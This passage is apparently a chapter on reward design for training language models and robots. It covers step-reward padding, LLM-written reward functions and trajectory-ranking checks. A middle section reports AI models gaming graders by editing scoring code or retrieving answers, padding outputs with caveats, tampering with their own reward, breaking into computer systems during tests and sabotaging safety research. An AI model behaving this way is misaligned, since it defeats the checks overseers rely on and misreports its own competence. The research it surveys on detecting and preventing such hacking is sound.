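The designer can reward the result, the steps or both. For a *final reward*, a program compares the model's answer with a known correct one or runs tests on finished code, and the return is that single reward. Step rewards usually come from a *process reward model*, a second network trained to score each step of the reasoning. The return is then the sum of these scores, which can favour the wrong behaviour, as it did for robots.

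### Ten trivial steps and three useful ones

Suppose a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). One answer solves a problem in three useful steps that score 0.95 each, for a total of 2.85. Another takes ten trivial steps, such as restating the question, that score 0.9 each but make no progress. The second answer earns 9.0 despite its lower step scores. Discounting would give the first answer the higher total only if γ were below about 0.375.

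A reward for the correct answer has to be large to change this. If it is worth 5, the useful answer earns 7.85, which is still less than padding earns. The model earns the most by solving the problem and also padding the answer up to the length limit, much as the pacing robot docks on its last step.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this behaviour in a real model. The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics questions with these same weights, 5 for a correct answer and 1 for each point of step score. The model learned to write more and more short steps that contributed nothing.

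In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a number sequence. It opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. No step can score more than 1, so the answer, with a return of 146.42, must have had well over a hundred steps.

The last few steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20. These are sensible grades for poor steps, but they are positive, so each step still raised the total.

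The opening steps may have scored so well because of how Gao and colleagues labelled the training data. They had a larger model complete the solution eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it will often pass this test.

### Clipping and differencing

A fixed penalty for each step can solve this problem only if it is the right size. With a penalty of 0.5, the ten trivial steps still earn a total of 4.0, while the three useful steps earn 1.35. Gao and colleagues tested a length penalty on artificially padded solutions and found that these could still score higher than the correct ones.

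They proposed two other changes. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η from every score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0).

With η = 0.9, all the steps in both example answers earn 0, and a mistaken step that scores 0.2 earns −0.7. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding can no longer increase the return. But a threshold set too high would penalize sound steps and favour answers that stop early, like the robot that enters the pit to escape its step penalty.

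The second change, *Delta*, pays differences between neighbouring scores. If the scores are p₁, p₂, … and the answer has K steps, step k earns pₖ − pₖ₊₁. The last step but one earns its full score, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. The step rewards then add up to

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + pₖ₋₁ = p₁,

where the final term before the equals sign is the score of the last step but one. The useful answer now gets 0.95 from its step scores and the padded one 0.9, however long it is.

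The same cancellation happens from any later step k, so the step rewards from k onwards add up to that step's own score. In effect, training credits each step with only its own score and the final reward for a correct answer. Knox and Stone's agents with γ = 0 likewise counted only the immediate human praise for each action. Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, because the total still includes p₁, which depends on what the model writes first.

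Gao and colleagues measured the results on MATH, a set of competition problems. In every row of the table after the first two, they added the extra reward to the reward for a correct answer.

| Reward during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Plus a learned estimate of whether the answer is correct | 30.57% |
| Plus raw step scores | 11.16% |
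| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Plus step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for raw step scores comes from the first of five passes through the training questions, because performance fell further after that. Raw scores left the model much worse than before training. The best combination beat the plain reward for correct answers by less than one percentage point, so the remedies mostly prevented damage. They added little for stronger models of the time. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct went from 83.30% to 83.38% when Gao and colleagues trained it with both rewards.

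### The minimum in place of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, kept the step scores and changed how the learner combines them. Their process reward model can give negative scores, so adding the scores up creates a different incentive, to leave out steps that would score below zero. In one answer from their training runs, three steps of preparation scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The six steps of actual solution, several of them wrong, scored −0.17 in total. The whole answer earned 2.54, whereas the preparation alone would have earned 2.71.

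Training on the sum made the preparation more likely and the mistaken solution steps less likely, so the models learned to talk about a problem without solving it. Unlike padding, which earns reward by lengthening an episode, this behavior avoided losing reward by leaving out solution steps that might be wrong.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest step score in the answer. People who use a process reward model to choose among finished answers often rank them this way already. The method suits mathematics, where one false step can ruin a proof however many good steps surround it. In the example above, the lowest score is −0.70, and good preparation cannot offset it. Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame.

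Their method needs no new training algorithm. They multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with the weights adding up to 1, and let the existing code sum the results. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum. The ten trivial steps each score 0.9 and get a weight of 0.1, so their total is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which is less than the 0.95 for the three useful steps.

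The researchers trained three open models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. In one version, all rewards came from the process reward model. In another, the only reward was 1 for a correct final answer. A third version combined both kinds of reward, but with known answers for only a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Step scores (minimum) | Final answers | Both |
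|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

When the step rewards were summed, training collapsed after 25 steps, and by step 80 the average score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B had dropped to about 30%. Training with the minimum step reward took about 30% as many steps as training with final-answer rewards alone to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

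The 53.3% result calls for some caution because nearly all of the gain over step scores alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four, the average difference is only 0.6 points. The advantage of combining both rewards looks more solid for Qwen2.5-7B, which improved on four of the five benchmarks and tied on AMC23.

The minimum has its own weakness, because an extra step can lower it but never raise it. A short answer with nothing to object to is therefore hard to outscore. After about 270 training steps, the model trained only on step scores began to reply with phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment without final rewards. They attribute it to the process reward model, which scores text from left to right and so gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows.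 Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this, since an empty reply never earns that reward.

### Rewards for each turn

Training agents has revived interest in step rewards because, as *EIBench* (2026) points out, a single final score does not show which turn helped or hurt. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys the many proposed methods, including some in which another language model judges each turn. Adding up mostly positive judgements would again reward the agent for padding its work with extra turns.

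Some recent methods reward the change a step makes instead of grading the step itself. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of an agent's position from the probability a fixed reference model assigns to the correct answer, given what the agent has found so far. Each tool call earns the change in that value. Ignoring discounting, a search that raises the value from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.3, and repeating it earns nothing because the value stays at 0.5. Tao and colleagues note that the one-step part of their reward cancels across redundant calls in this way.

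*EIBench* applies a similar idea to emotional support. Its simulator updates a simulated user's emotional state after every reply, and each change is the reward for that turn. If improvements and setbacks are weighted equally, a model cannot increase its total reward by upsetting the user and then comforting them.

The benefit of step rewards is less clear for agents. *VETTA* (2026) reports a method that assigns credit both to whole turns and to the tokens inside them. With this method, a small model solved 84.9% of puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, when trained on sparse rewards and 80.7% when trained on dense ones. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compares ways of dividing credit among an agent's turns. Concentrating credit on the turns that made progress worked no better than concentrating it on random turns, and spreading it evenly worked better than either.

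Most projects still judge agents by whether they complete the task, according to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026). A completion rate would not show that an agent had padded its work with many pointless turns before reaching the right result.

### When only the result earns reward

A model that receives only a final reward earns nothing extra for taking trivial steps or making an episode longer. But if it can influence the grader, it can still get the reward without doing the task. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of passing a set of tests if it writes the code honestly and a 90% chance if it interferes with the tests. If a pass earns 1, the expected return is 0.3 for writing the code honestly and 0.9 for interfering.

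A designer could find the fault by comparing these two returns, but only if they knew that interference was possible. The designer of the robot arm that flipped its brick over faced the same problem, but a language model can also read the code that scores it and may fully understand what the designer wanted.

The example also suggests why hard tasks encourage cheating. As the chance of solving a task honestly falls, the exploit's advantage grows, and when a task has no honest solution, the exploit is the only way to score.

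### How often models exploit the grader

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, gave some of the first detailed figures on how often AI models cheat. OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The methods included changing the scoring code and finding the answer that the grader used for comparison. METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make them hard to cheat on.

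The difference between the two sets may have arisen because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench. METR also suggests that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, or that the software around the model may have contributed.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. On one optimisation task, METR counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat, with twenty runs for each wording of the prompt. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and stayed at 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat". It was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. That increase amounts to only three runs, but no wording came close to solving the problem. The cheating did not seem to come from confusion about the aim. After the model had produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention,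 and it answered no every time.

These runs were tests, so the model received no reward for its score. METR treats the cheating as evidence of habits that earned reward during training.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several later figures on newer models and different tasks. One comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside four large developers. Another comes from Cursor, a coding tools company, which had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judge whether each successful solution was original or retrieved. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates on coding problems that have no honest solution. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra on a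 test that tempts the model to cheat on hard problems.

| Model | Test | Measured rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HCAST | 0.7% of runs | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks | About 80% of attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks | 63% of successes retrieved a known solution | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45.0%, or 37.5% when told not to cheat | *Section 4a* |
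| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to cheat | *Section 4a* |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's test of temptation to cheat | 0.0% | Transformer |

The rates range from zero to 80%, but we cannot use them to identify a trend or rank models. Only some of the tests can be passed without cheating. Cursor's percentage is a share of successful solutions, while METR's figure for o3 is a share of all runs. Detection is also imperfect. When METR compared two methods on the same runs, each missed cheating that the other caught.

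Cheating can distort other measurements. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same software. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measure of what the model can do.

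Pan and colleagues found that larger networks often exploited a faulty reward more, but the evidence for language models is mixed. Rogero reports that Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, more capable models also cheated more, except among Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less overall.

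A rate of zero is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's test for GPT-6 Astra closely resembles the conditions of an earlier incident, in which OpenAI models attacked outside computer systems, apparently to cheat on a test. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate that incident, told readers not to be reassured when specific misbehaviours fall from a high rate to almost zero. OpenAI likewise acknowledges, in a change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

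### What developers anticipated and changed

The fullest account from a developer is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had long expected that some training environments would reward cheating, but it kept missing particular cases, partly because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It had been building detection tools since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose reward hacking it noticed only late in training, and by spring 2026 it was automatically reviewing every environment before and during training.

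In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. This looks a lot like the padding that Gao and colleagues observed, but Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the reward, so we don't know whether each caveat added to the total reward.

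OpenAI had a similar surprise with a reward model meant to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. Rogero recounts that the reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models. Calculating returns would not have predicted this behavior, because the fault was in how the reward model scored answers.

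In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software, introduced a common specification for rewards, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Figures on how often designers' work needs repair are rare, though this one does not separate faulty rewards from other defects. Some faults remained after they were detected because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

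Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew to be exploitable, to test what might have happened without these checks. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other computer systems and tampered with its own reward function to get a higher score. The model had behaved less badly before this training. An earlier Anthropic study had found that learning to cheat also made a model more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) followed up on that study outside a company's production training.

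Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to several incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Its later investigation found no single root cause, and it admitted that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. The company has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward bad behaviour.

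Developers could instead penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this also rewards cheating the monitor misses, and suggests using the monitor to find faults in the scoring code and then fixing them. Rogero describes another approach, *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. A model that exploits the reward is then following instructions, so the habit is less likely to spread to other kinds of misbehaviour. But the exploit still earns reward, so the designer still has to find it and fix the grader.

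## Reward functions written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions as Python code, mostly for simulated robots. These reward functions often match or beat those written by human experts. Usually, the model writes many reward functions, and researchers train an agent on each and keep the best. This search can succeed even if the model writes the functions without accounting for total reward.

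### How Eureka and Text2Reward work

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the best-known system around GPT-4. It repeats four steps:

1. The model reads a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward function, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
3. A fitness function, which serves as the task metric, scores the policies. Eureka keeps the reward function behind the best one.
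4. The model gets that function back, along with a record of how its terms, the task score and the episode length changed during training, and writes 16 revised versions.

Each Eureka run tries 80 reward functions over five rounds, and Ma and colleagues made five runs for each task. Eureka's rewards did better than human-written ones on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks. Eureka also improved human-written rewards when it started from them, even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into rewards. This fits what happened when experts tried the Hungry Thirsty task.

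*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses human feedback in place of the fitness function. The language model reads an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position" and a compact description of the environment, then writes the reward code. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again. After training, a person watches videos of the agent and comments in plain language, and the model revises the code. For example, when a four-legged robot told to lie down did so the wrong way up, the user could say which way its torso should face. Even without such comments, the generated rewards performed about as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

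Both systems automate trial and error. The experts in the Hungry Thirsty study tried about four reward functions each, and Eureka tries twenty times as many. Trial and error is easier to defend in Eureka than in the driving papers because Eureka's fitness function stays fixed, as Booth and colleagues recommended. But the search still favours reward functions that work with one learning algorithm, and its results are only as good as the fitness function.

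A search that selects reward functions by their results can also keep code with obvious faults. Ma and colleagues print a reward function for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. At every step, it gives up to 0.5 for matching the target and up to 0.3 for having a fingertip near the object, but no bonus for success. An attempt succeeds when the object comes within 0.1 radians (about 5.7 degrees) of the target, and many of the environments then set a new target. If this one does, holding the object 6 degrees away earns about 98% of the maximum orientation reward at every step, while succeeding would lower the reward until the hand had turned the object again. A hand that always stops just short of the target would then earn the highest return.

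An agent might never learn to hold the object so precisely, and Eureka would discard the function if it led to few successes. The code also penalizes fast rotation, but the penalty is largest just above the permitted speed and almost disappears at higher speeds.

### Which parts of the search help

Many later systems changed parts of this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares them on equal terms, using a benchmark called BIRD. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) comes from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, who implemented 14 published systems and compared six. Besides Eureka, these were:

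- R\*, which extends Eureka by swapping terms between reward functions
- REvolve, which maintains several populations of reward functions and combines or alters their members
- RF-Agent, in which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange all earlier attempts in a tree and search it for promising branches
- CARD, which revises one function at a time and skips training if the new version fails a cheaper check
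- RDA, which never sees the benchmark score and has a vision-language model judge images of the trained agent instead

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD, which trained four. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the other. No other system consistently beat the rest.

The researchers then tested 30 design choices separately, adding each to Eureka, RDA or CARD wherever it applied. Only four clearly helped:

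- judging each reward function by the saved policy with the highest return under that function, instead of by the last policy
- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its earlier work

The first of these uses the return, but only to choose among policies after training. It doesn't show whether a different behaviour would have earned more.

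Extra rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the functions were weighted sums and the model mainly adjusted the weights. They also measured how far each function was from the benchmark's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On most tasks, revision did not bring the functions closer, and closeness barely predicted the benchmark score. Revision found rewards that trained better policies without recovering the benchmark's reward.

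In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that testing candidate reward functions with short training runs can mislead, although it would take less compute. They copied a partly trained policy, trained each copy briefly on a different reward function and compared the results. While the policy was still weak, the rankings were unreliable or favoured a dense reward that was useful only early on. In a cabinet-opening task with prepared rewards, starting with the dense reward and then switching to one closer to the task gave a final success score of 0.163, compared with 0.022 when the second reward was used throughout.

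### Which reward function is at fault?

These experiments involve at least two reward functions. The agent trains on the one written by the language model, and researchers usually judge the result with the benchmark's human-written *reference reward*. Strange behaviour could come from a fault in either.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. One reward function written by a language model gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, and it learned to walk in circles, succeeding in only about 5% of episodes. At their discount factor of 0.99, earning 0.02 at every step forever is worth 2, twice as much as a reward of 1 for finishing at once. Wang and colleagues call this fault *reward flooding*. The other recurring fault in the functions they examined was misuse of the environment's code,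 such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

When the BIRD researchers checked behaviour as well as scores, they found the opposite problem of policies that scored well but behaved badly. Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each completed its task and how natural it looked. On HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies scored above 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In another group of tasks, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

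The raters had helped write the paper and knew the study's purpose, although they could not see which system had produced each clip. They agreed less about naturalness than about completion, but on HumanoidBench, 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

To test whether the reference reward was faulty, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. Since neither policy involved training or a reward written by a language model, the fault must lie in the reference reward. The rewards written by language models may also have been faulty, but a high score on a faulty reference can't show whether they were.

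A search that selects reward functions using a faulty measure will favour those that exploit its faults. In Eureka's humanoid task, for instance, the fitness function measured only running speed. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a person's written comments, the robot ran a little slower but more steadily, and most of the 20 people who compared the videos preferred the steadier run.

An AI judge can replace the reference, but its ratings can be less accurate than those of human raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's ratings of the highest-scoring policies in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. Contact force and speed are hard to see in a few still images, so the researchers recommend giving the judge those measurements.

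### Do language models work out returns?

No published study appears to have measured how often language models calculate returns when they write rewards. The indirect evidence comes from the prompts, faults in the reward code, and checks researchers have added.

Eureka's prompts include advice to keep rewards within a fixed range and to rescale any term that is much larger than the others. This advice concerns the size of the reward at each step, not the total. The prompts contain no instruction to compare the returns of two behaviours. The model might account for the total without such an instruction, and the feedback includes episode lengths, which could help it detect an agent that is stalling.

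Wang and colleagues tested whether warnings about faults help a language model revise its reward function. In every version of their experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw the results of a short training run and then revised the reward function it had written. One version also gave it a list of common faults, including reward flooding, and another gave it both the list and the fault that an automatic check had detected. The table gives the success rates of the finished agents on two grid tasks.

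| Feedback to the model | DoorKey (key, door and goal) | KeyCorridor (key and corridor) |
|---|---|---|
| Training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Plus a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Plus the detected fault | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list made a clear difference on KeyCorridor, which suggests that the model did not reliably avoid these faults without it. But the list covered several faults, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the warning about accumulation. The other differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance. Haiku is also a small model. When Wang and colleagues gave three models, including Claude Opus 5, the warnings from the start, further revision had no statistically clear benefit on either task.

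One automatic check runs after training and flags a reward function if agents earn a lot of reward but seldom succeed. It can raise false alarms. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing the check raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

CARD comes closer to comparing returns before training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, save successful and failed trajectories from earlier rounds and score them with each new reward function. If too few of the successes score above the failures, CARD skips training and gives the model examples of the wrong ordering. In one task, where a robot had to unlock a door, the model responded to this feedback by adding a large reward for success, and the next policy succeeded much more often. A language model can evidently use such a comparison when a program makes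 it. (Human designers can also rank trajectories, as later trials show.)

CARD compares the average reward per step instead of the total. Sun and colleagues chose this because failed runs often last longer and can collect more reward by continuing. But a designer needs to know when failed runs earn more in total, and the average can hide this. Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 for every step near the goal and another 5 for reaching it, which ends the episode. Without discounting, a successful run of ten steps earns 10, or 1 per step, while a failed run that stays near the goal for 100 steps earns 50, or 0.5 per step. CARD would accept this function even though the agent earns five times as much by failing.

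RF-Agent instead prompts the language model to consider how an expert would do the task and rate how likely the reward function is to produce an expert-level policy. An accurate rating would have to take the return into account, but the model gives only the rating, and the prompt does not require any calculation. When the BIRD researchers added such ratings to a version of RDA with tree search, they found no sign of a benefit on four robot-arm tasks, though the test was too small to rule one out.

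Other researchers have focused on the sizes of the rewards. *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the terms a model writes are not guaranteed to be numerically coherent with each other, and adds a separate reward for the end of the task. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, found that language models are better at proposing terms than at choosing their weights. They set the weights with Bayesian optimisation, a numerical search that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next values to try. Each trial still requires training an agent, so the weights are found by further trial and error rather than by calculating returns.

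During development, the BIRD researchers also checked before training whether each AI-written reward function gave an expert policy more reward than a random one. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, so they removed it. The model's rewards therefore usually favour competent behaviour over aimless movement, but a random policy is a weak comparison. It rarely gets near the goal, so it rarely collects the rewards for staying there. A policy that approached the goal and then waited would have tested the functions for the fault that CARD's averaging hides.

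## Trials of methods that help designers compare returns

A designer can also compare more than two returns by ranking a short list of trajectories they can order with confidence, then checking whether the returns give the same ranking. A useful list includes a run that succeeds, one that does nothing, one that loops, one that quits early and one that fails badly.

Suppose the robot starts beside the door, ten steps from its dock. Every step earns −1, stepping onto a square halfway to the dock earns an extra 5, and docking earns an extra 30. Falling into a pit next to the start earns an extra −20. The episode ends when the robot docks, falls into the pit or leaves through the door. The returns below assume a limit of 200 steps and no discounting.

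| Behaviour | A person's ranking | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the dock | Best | 25 |
| Leave through the door | Middle | −1 |
| Stand still | Middle | −200 |
| Keep stepping on and off the halfway square | Middle | 290 |
| Fall into the pit | Worst | −21 |

The person may have no firm opinion about the order of the three middle runs. That leaves seven pairs with a clear order, since docking should rank above the other four runs and the middle three should rank above the pit. The designer needs to compute only five returns to see that two of the seven pairs are in the wrong order. Looping has a higher return than docking, and falling into the pit has a higher return than standing still. Giving the halfway bonus only once corrects the first error, and raising the pit penalty to 200 corrects the second.

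### From a yes-or-no check to a score

Knox calls a reward function perfectly *aligned* if it puts outcomes in the same order as the person it is meant to serve. The outcomes include gambles as well as single trajectories, because an agent can rarely be sure what will happen. Knox's driving example has the same returns as the indifference-point calculation in the driving audit (10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash), and they are in the right order. But a policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of

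0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4,

which is higher than the return from staying parked. Hardly anyone would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, so the reward function is misaligned.

Muslimani and colleagues credit this example to Knox and MacGlashan's *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (2024). That paper describes ways to find out whether a reward function is misaligned, but they don't measure by how much. Muslimani and colleagues therefore proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

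σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs whose order is the same in the person's ranking and in the returns, and Q is the number whose order is opposite. X is the number of pairs that tie only in the returns, and Y is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's rank correlation, so it also runs from −1 to 1.

The driving example has four outcomes and so six pairs. Ranking the outcomes by return matches the person's ranking on every pair except staying parked and the gamble, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6), or about 0.67. The person doesn't have to rank every pair. For the robot's original reward function, the seven clear pairs give (5 − 2)/7, or about 0.43.

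A positive score can hide a serious error because the score weights every pair of outcomes equally. On the same four outcomes, the CARLA reward function from the driving audit would score 0.33, although it ranks a guaranteed crash above staying parked. A perfect score can also mislead. If Knox's crash return were −100 instead of −50, the gamble's expected return would be −1 and the score would be 1. But a car that crashed on one trip in a hundred would still have an expected return of 8.9, far above the return for staying parked.

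The score therefore depends on which runs are in the list. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including clearly different kinds of behaviour, which they got by saving runs from partly trained agents. To find out how many runs a person would have to rank, they scored 54 reward functions for the Hungry Thirsty task on small sets of runs and on a set of 1,200. Scores from 12 runs had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from the 1,200, and scores from 25 runs had one of 0.93. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.83 means that about 91% of pairs of reward functions were in the same order in both cases. Both correlations come from one small grid world, and a task with more ways to go wrong might need a longer list.

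### Eleven practitioners choose between reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 self-described reinforcement-learning practitioners, all of whom had done research in the field. The participants learned the rules of Hungry Thirsty, played it themselves, and received a ranking of 12 runs with video clips. The ranking was presented as an expert's, but the researchers had ranked the runs by the task metric.

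Participants then chose the better of two finished reward functions, four times in each of three conditions. They could consult the ranking and the videos throughout. In one condition they saw only the reward functions. In another they also saw each function's coefficient, and in the third they also saw a plot comparing the expert's order with the order of the returns. The researchers had determined which function was better by training three simple algorithms on each one with a range of settings.

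| Help given | Better function chosen | Average workload rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 3.19 |
| Coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

Without help, six of the eleven participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. One of them wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". Three others made no mistakes without help, so the coefficient could not improve their choices.

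Muslimani and colleagues report in their abstract that the coefficient increased the success rate "by 41%". This must be a relative increase, since the rise from 65% to 93% is only 28 percentage points. They do not show the calculation, but eleven people making four choices each would give 44 choices per condition. A rise from 29 correct choices to 41 would be a 41% increase and would closely match the reported percentages.

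Participants were given an expert's ranking that contained no errors, because it came from the same task metric that determined which agents had done better. A real expert would sometimes rank runs wrongly. Participants took about half as long when they had the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Muslimani and colleagues acknowledge that the times leave out the work of producing the ranking.

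Participants could have chosen correctly in eleven of the twelve pairs without the coefficient, by noticing that only the worse function gave a positive reward for being hungry and not thirsty, the fault that kept P25's agent at the water. The 65% success rate suggests that many practitioners did not notice this, which fits what Booth and colleagues saw when experts wrote rewards for the same task. But the trial provides little evidence about pairs that differ in subtler ways, or about how much the coefficient would help someone write a reward function from scratch.

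### Treating the written reward as evidence

The coefficient leaves the designer to correct the reward function. Other methods assume that the function is flawed and have a program allow for that. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, which the agent should interpret in the light of the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that

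P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × R),

where R is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. A designer is therefore most likely to write a function that works well there. The number β expresses how skilled the program assumes the designer to be. From this assumption, the program works backwards to a probability for each possible true reward.

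Suppose a designer trains a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. A true reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalizes it would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward function doesn't show which is correct. If each step reduces the reward by 1 and a path across lava saves four steps, the path is better by 4 if lava is harmless and worse by 2 if crossing it reduces the reward by 6. If both are equally likely, the path is better by 1 on average, so a robot that maximised expected reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, so it goes round the lava.

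"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland, where lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one of them. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when its reward depended directly on those numbers. When the reward depended on a program that first classified each square as grass, dirt or target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the program could mistake lava for the target.

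No people took part in these experiments, and in the simpler versions the researchers drew the written reward function at random. They point out that a cautious robot avoids pleasant surprises as well as dangerous ones, and that their model of the designer leaves out systematic mistakes.

That last limitation matters because myopic design is a systematic mistake. The model fits a designer who adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well in training and then stops. Many of the functions in the Hungry Thirsty study were valid only on the easier layouts, so an agent that treated them as evidence about those layouts would have had reason to be careful elsewhere. The model does not fit a designer who grades states without watching the result. If that designer's reward makes a robot pace in the training environment, the program will treat the pacing as evidence that the designer wants it.

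### One environment at a time

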